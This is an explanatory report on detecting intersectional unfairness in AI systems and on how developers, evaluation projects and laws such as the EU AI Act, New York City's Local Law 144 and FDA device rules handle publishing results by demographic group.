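### Fair by race and by gender, but not by both

A system can pass every comparison on an evaluator's list and still treat some people as badly as possible. Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2017), in *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering*, give an example with four equally large groups, in which a system approves only Black men and white women:

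| Approved | Men | Women | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| White | 0% | 100% | 50% |
| Everyone | 50% | 50% | 50% |

The approval rates are identical when split by race or by gender alone. These separate splits hide the problem completely, whereas in Gender Shades, separate splits by skin tone and sex only understated it. According to *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), a 2019 follow-up by Kearns and colleagues found that common fairness methods often equalize results for single attributes but leave substantial differences between combinations of attributes.

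An evaluator who checks every possible group will find any imperfect system unfair, because one of those groups consists of exactly the people the system got wrong. The evaluator has to limit the search to groups that people can define in advance from attributes such as race, sex and disability. Even then, the number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of attributes.

Kearns and colleagues prove that finding the worst-treated combination is as hard as a well-known problem in machine learning, for which no method is both fast and guaranteed to work. But ordinary learning software often works on such problems in practice, so they use it for the search. One program learns to make predictions, and another looks for the group whose false positive rate differs most from the overall rate. The method then penalizes the first program for that difference and repeats the process.

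They tried this by predicting which of 1,994 US communities were among the 30% with the most violent crime. The search covered groups defined by weighted combinations of 18 attributes, mostly about race. The resulting models ranged from 12% error with an unfairness of 0.025 to 21% error with no unfairness, compared with 30% error from predicting low crime everywhere. These results come from the data the models learned from, so they don't show how accurate or fair the models would be on new communities.

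Unfairness here means the size of a group multiplied by the distance between its false positive rate and the overall one. The size is the share of all communities that belong to the group and actually have lower crime. A value of 0.025 could describe a group with a size of 10% and a false positive rate 25 points from the overall rate. Multiplying by size keeps the search from singling out tiny groups whose rates differ by chance, but it also leaves tiny groups almost unprotected. With a limit of 0.01, a group that made up less than 1% of the data would pass whatever its false positive rate.

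## What has been tried to get group results published, and has it worked?

An outsider needs a separate result for each person or test item to search for combinations of groups that a system treats badly, as Kearns and colleagues did. Developers seldom publish those results. Researchers have tried to persuade them by proposing open data and standard report forms, and some governments have passed laws. The voluntary projects have gathered many results, but few for groups of people. The laws have produced some group results, though far fewer than their wording suggests.

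### Publishing the result for every item

*Rethink reporting of evaluation results in AI* (Burnell, Schellaert and colleagues, 2023) proposed that researchers publish each system's result on every test item, together with the item's labels. For a speech recognition test, this would be a file with one row per recording, listing the error rate, the speaker's age, sex and dialect, and a code for the speaker. A reader could then calculate the error rate for older women with a particular dialect, even if the developer had never thought of that group. The reader could also use the speaker codes to account for several recordings by one person when calculating the margin of error.

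Results for individual test items allow comparisons that group scores don't. Burnell and colleagues describe an AI system that outperformed six radiologists overall at breast cancer screening but missed some cancers that all six found. They also asked researchers to publish breakdowns themselves, explain how they average results, and design tests that vary the features likely to matter. Few researchers were publishing enough for others to break down the results. A 2018 analysis they cite found that only 4% of papers at leading AI venues reported their results in full.

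More results for individual test items are now available. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) introduces OpenEval, an archive of over 10.7 million responses from 444 models to more than 160,000 items. Each entry includes the original item, the wording the model received, the model's settings, the response and the response's score.

One analysis of the archive shows why it helps to leave the choice of breakdown open. In bAbI Task 15, which was meant to measure simple deduction, models read that wolves are afraid of mice and that Emily is a wolf, then have to work out what Emily fears. When the researchers grouped the items by which models tended to get them right, the groups largely matched the correct answers. All 240 items with the answer "sheep" fell into one group, and 326 of the 332 with the answer "wolf" fell into another. The scores therefore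 depended partly on which animals a model tended to name, and no developer would have thought to publish scores by animal in advance.

### Leaks, privacy and cost

Once test items are online, developers may train on them, deliberately or by accident, which inflates later scores. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* argues that a public record of test items helps developers filter them out of their training data, but this works only if developers want to filter them. The paper also suggests hidden test sets, access for verified researchers, and release after an embargo, which are more convincing solutions.

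An evaluator could also keep the questions secret and publish only the scores and group labels, which are all that a breakdown by group requires. But outsiders then couldn't add their own labels, and Burnell and colleagues see letting them do so as one of the benefits of releasing the data.

Privacy is harder to protect, because the labels can identify people. A public file with a row for each patient could expose the identities of the six Hispanic women over 80 in the earlier hospital sample, particularly if it also listed dates or diagnoses. Burnell and colleagues accept that some results have to stay private for this reason. A hospital could still give approved researchers access, or publish scores for broader groups.

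Releasing results takes modest effort, since the responses already exist and someone only has to convert, check and upload them. Labeling the items takes much more work. An archive also can't supply labels that nobody collected. Researchers can use exam questions to check whether a model is better at physics than at law, but they can't use them to measure how well it understands older women, however they break down the results.

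Researchers also have personal reasons to withhold results. Burnell and colleagues mention the fear that others will find flaws in a system or use the data to publish first. They suggest that funders require grant recipients to release their results, and that each set of results get its own identifier so other researchers can cite it.

### Two projects called evaluation cards

Two teams have proposed standard forms with nearly identical names. The shorter one, *EvalCards* (Dhar, Sánchez Villegas and colleagues, 2025), lists the input types, output types and languages a developer tested, and the results of capability and safety tests, with the metric and prompting method for each. Developers can add footnotes, but the form has no field for results by group of people.

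This omission seems deliberate. Dhar and colleagues criticize the original model cards for demanding too much work, such as detailed demographic evaluation and intersectional analysis. They wanted a form that developers could fill in quickly at every release. Developers may well complete more forms as a result, but the new form leaves out the part of the model card that they were already neglecting.

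Dhar and colleagues tried the form on three models and did not measure reporting more widely. One was OLMo 2, an open model from Ai2, whose developers had published a single average for safety across six data sets. Dhar and colleagues complained that the average made it impossible to tell how the model handled any specific risk. Their completed form still shows only that average, 80.6, because a form can't recover scores that a developer left out.

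*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) describes the larger project, which collects existing results automatically instead of asking developers to fill in a form. By June 2026, it covered 5,816 models, 635 benchmarks and about 102,000 results from 30 organizations. Each score has a path that shows where it came from: the benchmark family, the composite index (if any), the benchmark, the "split" and the metric. A split is a part of a benchmark, such as algebra questions or tasks in the Python programming language.

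The EvalEval Coalition's checklist for evaluators includes questions about how overall and subgroup results relate and how the evaluator weighted them, but none of the fields its software collects is specifically for groups of people. According to its website, *Evaluation Cards*, undisclosed fields appear next to disclosed ones because "gaps are data." This is a good principle, but it works only for fields that exist. A visitor can see that a developer didn't disclose a setting, but not that the developer never tested the model on older users.

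Reuel, Chim and colleagues found large gaps even in basic information:

- For 96.5% of combinations of model, benchmark and metric, at least one setting needed to repeat the test was missing, such as the maximum length of the response.
- Only one party had reported results for 98.2% of pairs of model and benchmark.
- Where several organizations had reported comparable scores, the scores differed by more than the project's 5% threshold in 94 of 181 cases.

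Hugging Face reported a score of 20.9% for Llama 3.2 on the MMLU-Pro benchmark, while Arcadia Impact reported 61.8%. Llama 3.2 comes in several sizes, so they may not have tested the same model. But a reader who compared one group's score from Hugging Face with another group's from Arcadia Impact could easily mistake such a difference for bias.

In the project's data, the median benchmark had only 10.7% of its documentation fields filled in, largely because the software had matched descriptive cards to only 211 of the 635 benchmarks. Among the benchmarks reported for GPT-5, those with a card were 93% complete and the rest 11%. Some benchmarks without a card may have good documentation that the software had not yet processed, so the low median is weaker evidence about developers than it seems.

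### Group performance in the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act refers directly to group results twice, both times for systems it classes as high-risk, such as software for hiring, credit scoring or border control. Article 13 requires providers to give customers instructions that include, "when appropriate," the system's "performance regarding specific persons or groups of persons" on which it is meant to be used. Annex IV requires technical documentation that covers accuracy for such persons or groups as well as overall expected accuracy.

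Neither duty applies yet, so there is no evidence on how well providers will comply. The Act originally set August 2026 as the starting date for most high-risk uses. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amending law in force since July 27 moved the high-risk duties to December 2, 2027 for uses listed in the Act, such as hiring, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws cover.

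The Act doesn't list the groups to compare or the metrics to use, so one hiring company could report accuracy by sex and another false negatives by age. A provider can also cite the words "when appropriate" to argue that group results don't belong in the instructions at all. Annex IV has no such qualification, but its documentation is for regulators and the bodies that assess compliance, not the public.

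For most of the listed uses, the provider also assesses its own compliance before sale. It may conclude that a listed system isn't high-risk, for example because the system performs only a narrow procedural task, but this exception doesn't cover systems that profile people.

Some group results may still become public, because the Act, as adopted in 2024, creates an EU database in which providers of many high-risk systems must file their instructions for use. Providers do not have to file the instructions for systems used in law enforcement, migration and border control, although the case for a minimum standard for every group is especially strong in those areas.

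Neither provision covers general-purpose chatbots unless someone builds them into a high-risk system, so a developer can release a language model in the EU without reporting results by group.

### New York City's impact ratio

Local Law 144 is much more specific. It covers private employers and city agencies in New York City that use certain automated tools to screen people for jobs or promotions. An independent auditor must have examined the tool within the past year, and the employer must publish a summary of the results. *Null Compliance* (2024) describes the law as the first in the world to require published bias audits of commercial algorithms. Enforcement began on July 5, 2023.

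The city's rules fix both the groups and the metric. The auditor calculates results by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two:

Selection rate = people in the group whom the tool selects / people in the group who applied

Impact ratio = the group's selection rate / the highest selection rate of any group

The table applies these formulas to a hypothetical tool. It includes only two of the racial and ethnic categories a real audit would cover, to keep the table short.

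| | Applicants | Selected | Selection rate | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 500 | 142 | 28.4% | 1.00 |
| Women | 500 | 130 | 26.0% | 0.92 |
| White | 800 | 224 | 28.0% | 1.00 |
| Black | 200 | 48 | 24.0% | 0.86 |
| White men | 400 | 112 | 28.0% | 0.93 |
| White women | 400 | 112 | 28.0% | 0.93 |
| Black men | 100 | 30 | 30.0% | 1.00 |
| Black women | 100 | 18 | 18.0% | 0.60 |

The ratio for Black women is 18% / 30%, or 0.60. A rule of thumb in federal guidelines from 1978 treats a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination. The ratios for sex and race separately are above 0.8, and only those for the combined groups are below it. New York's rules would therefore expose the kind of hidden unfairness that Kearns and colleagues warned about.

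If a tool gives scores instead of selecting people, the auditor replaces the selection rate with the share of each group that scores above the overall median. Auditors may leave out the ratio for a group that makes up less than 2% of the data, but they must explain why and still publish the group's size and rate, which is better than silently dropping the group. The rules don't require margins of error, even though a measured rate of 18% among 100 applicants is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 12% to 27%.

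An impact ratio doesn't measure accuracy, so a tool that picked applicants at random would have ratios close to 1 for every large group. The ratio can also make a difference look small when most people pass. If a tool passes 95% of men and 85% of women, the ratio is 0.89, although women are rejected three times as often as men. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.60 and keep using the tool, subject to ordinary discrimination law.

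### How many employers published

Very few employers have published anything. Two months after enforcement began, Fleischer-Black could find results from only five companies (*NYC AI Audit Law*). For *Null Compliance*, 155 students then checked 391 employers and found audit reports from 18 of them and the required notices to job applicants from 13. Gerchick and colleagues (2025) tried to collect every public audit up to early November 2024. They found 44 reports covering 116 audits, with results for only about 2% of the Fortune 500, or roughly ten companies.

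These figures don't show how many employers broke the law, because it applies only if a tool substantially assists or replaces human judgment. Under the city's rules, this happens when an employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. An employer that counts the score as one factor among several can decide it has nothing to publish. *Null Compliance* takes its title from this problem. When an employer's website has no audit, an outsider can't tell whether the employer has no such tool, has decided that the law doesn't cover it, or is ignoring the law.

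Some employers have also complied without publishing results by avoiding the tools altogether, even though nobody was enforcing the law, according to Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024). PYMNTS's *Cornell University Finds Few Companies Disclosing AI Influence on Hiring* notes that many employers lack the data because they don't record applicants' race and gender.

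The published audits probably give too favorable a picture. Nearly all the ratios in *Null Compliance* were above 0.8. The tools may treat groups that equally, but an employer with a ratio of 0.60 has good reason to stop using the tool or decide that the law doesn't apply, because a rejected applicant could use the figure in a lawsuit. An average of the public ratios would therefore describe only the employers that were willing to publish.

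### What the state's auditors found

In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller published an audit of how New York City's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforced the law. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the Comptroller judged enforcement "ineffective" and criticized inaccurate compliance reviews.

The clearest evidence comes from 32 companies that both the department and the state's auditors examined. *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026), a guide for employers, reports that the department found one case of non-compliance and the auditors found 17 potential ones. Potential cases aren't proven violations, and one company may account for several. Still, both reviews used much the same public information, so the department missed problems that a more careful reader could find.

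The department also relied mainly on complaints, which work less well when people can't see the software. Applicants often don't know that an AI tool screened them, according to the Comptroller's announcement, reposted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025). The department had the most trouble spotting violations in the cases most important to find, when employers had neither disclosed their use of AI nor posted an audit.

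Fines are small for a single violation, at up to $500 for the first and $1,500 for later ones. But each day of illegal use is a separate violation, so a year of it could in theory cost more than $500,000. The low risk of being caught is therefore a bigger weakness than the size of the fines. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the department agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations.

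### Medical devices

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) is in a stronger position than New York City because companies need its authorization before they can sell most AI medical devices. It knows which devices exist and can ask for more data before authorizing one.

The FDA has mostly recommended reporting results by group instead of requiring it. Its 2017 guidance covers how to analyze and report device studies by age, race and ethnicity. A draft from January 2025, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*, recommends that companies submit results for relevant subgroups and includes an example of a model card for users. FDA guidance isn't legally binding, so a company can take another approach if the reviewers accept it.

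*A scoping review of reporting gaps in FDA-approved AI medical devices* (Muralidharan, Adewale and colleagues, 2024) examined the FDA's public documents for 692 devices authorized between 1995 and 2023. Only 3.6% of the documents gave the race or ethnicity of the people in the studies, and 81.6% did not give their ages. A document can list participants' races without reporting how well the device worked for each race, so the share with results by race can hardly be higher than 3.6%.

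Windecker, Baj and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizability of FDA-Approved Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use*, looked at 903 devices and found clinical studies reported for 505 of them. Of these, 145 (28.7%) had sex-specific data and 117 (23.2%) addressed age groups, or about 16% and 13% of all 903 devices.

Both reviews used public summaries, which are much shorter than the files companies submit. FDA reviewers may have seen group results that the summaries left out. If so, the devices would be safer than the figures suggest, but hospitals still couldn't use those results to choose between devices.

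The federal government has also become less interested in the subject. In January 2025, the FDA removed from its website draft guidance on recruiting more diverse participants for clinical studies. It restored the guidance only after a court order.

### Clinical decision software

Hospitals also use prediction software that the FDA doesn't review, often built into their electronic health records. A 2024 rule from the Department of Health and Human Services, known as HTI-1, covers some of these tools. Since January 2025, developers of certified health record software have had to give users facts about each predictive tool they supply, including how the developer tried to make the tool fair and any measures of its validity and fairness in test data.

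The rule let developers choose the fairness measure and the groups, and the information went to the software's users instead of the public. But a hospital could at least look up whether anyone had tested a tool for fairness.

In December 2025, the department proposed removing these model card requirements as part of HTI-5, a wider plan to cut regulation. Hospitals would then have to negotiate with each supplier for the same information. In January 2026, the FDA also revised its guidance on decision support software so that more of it can reach clinicians without FDA review. Both changes make it less likely that anyone outside the developer will see how a tool performs for different patients.

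### Who decides and who checks

| | Who decides whether it applies | Groups and metrics | Who sees the results | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local Law 144 | The employer | Fixed by the city | The public | The city, mostly after complaints |
| EU AI Act, from December 2027 | Mostly the provider | Chosen by the provider | Customers and regulators, sometimes the public | Mostly the provider before sale |
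| FDA device review | The FDA | Recommended by the FDA | The FDA, and the public in part | The FDA before sale |
| HTI-1 | The department, through certification | Chosen by the developer | Users of the software | The certification body |

Local Law 144 produced the most usable results, even though few employers published any. All its auditors use the same formula and nearly the same groups, so Gerchick and colleagues could study 116 audits together. Researchers couldn't do that with the EU instructions if each provider had chosen its own groups. But a fixed metric may be the wrong one. A ratio of selection rates doesn't measure whether a tool overlooks good candidates from one group more often than from another.

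The law failed mainly because employers decide whether it covers them and don't have to tell anyone what they decided. A simple change would be to require every large employer to file a statement each year, even if only to declare that it uses no covered tool. Failing to file would then be a clear violation, and the city could check a random sample of the filed statements without waiting for complaints.

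Companies can't exempt their own devices from the FDA review they need to sell them, but the FDA doesn't require a standard table of results in the public summary. Adding one, with a row for each sex, age band and racial or ethnic group, would cost little for companies that already have the figures. Other companies could mark rows "not tested", so hospitals would know which groups the device hadn't been tested on.

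The NIST face recognition test avoided most of these difficulties without requiring developers to publish anything. The agency chose the groups and metrics, tested the submitted algorithms itself and published the results under each developer's name. The results were therefore comparable, and developers could not withhold bad ones. This method requires a large set of suitable test data with group labels. Governments have such data for faces from border crossings, but not for job applications or chatbot conversations.

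A duty to report group results can cover only people whose group is known. New York's auditors must state how many of the people the tool assessed were of unknown sex or race, so readers can see how much data is missing. The EU goes further and allows providers, under strict conditions, to process sensitive personal data such as ethnicity to detect and correct bias. This removes one legal obstacle for companies that privacy rules had kept from testing, but applicants and patients can still decline to give the information.
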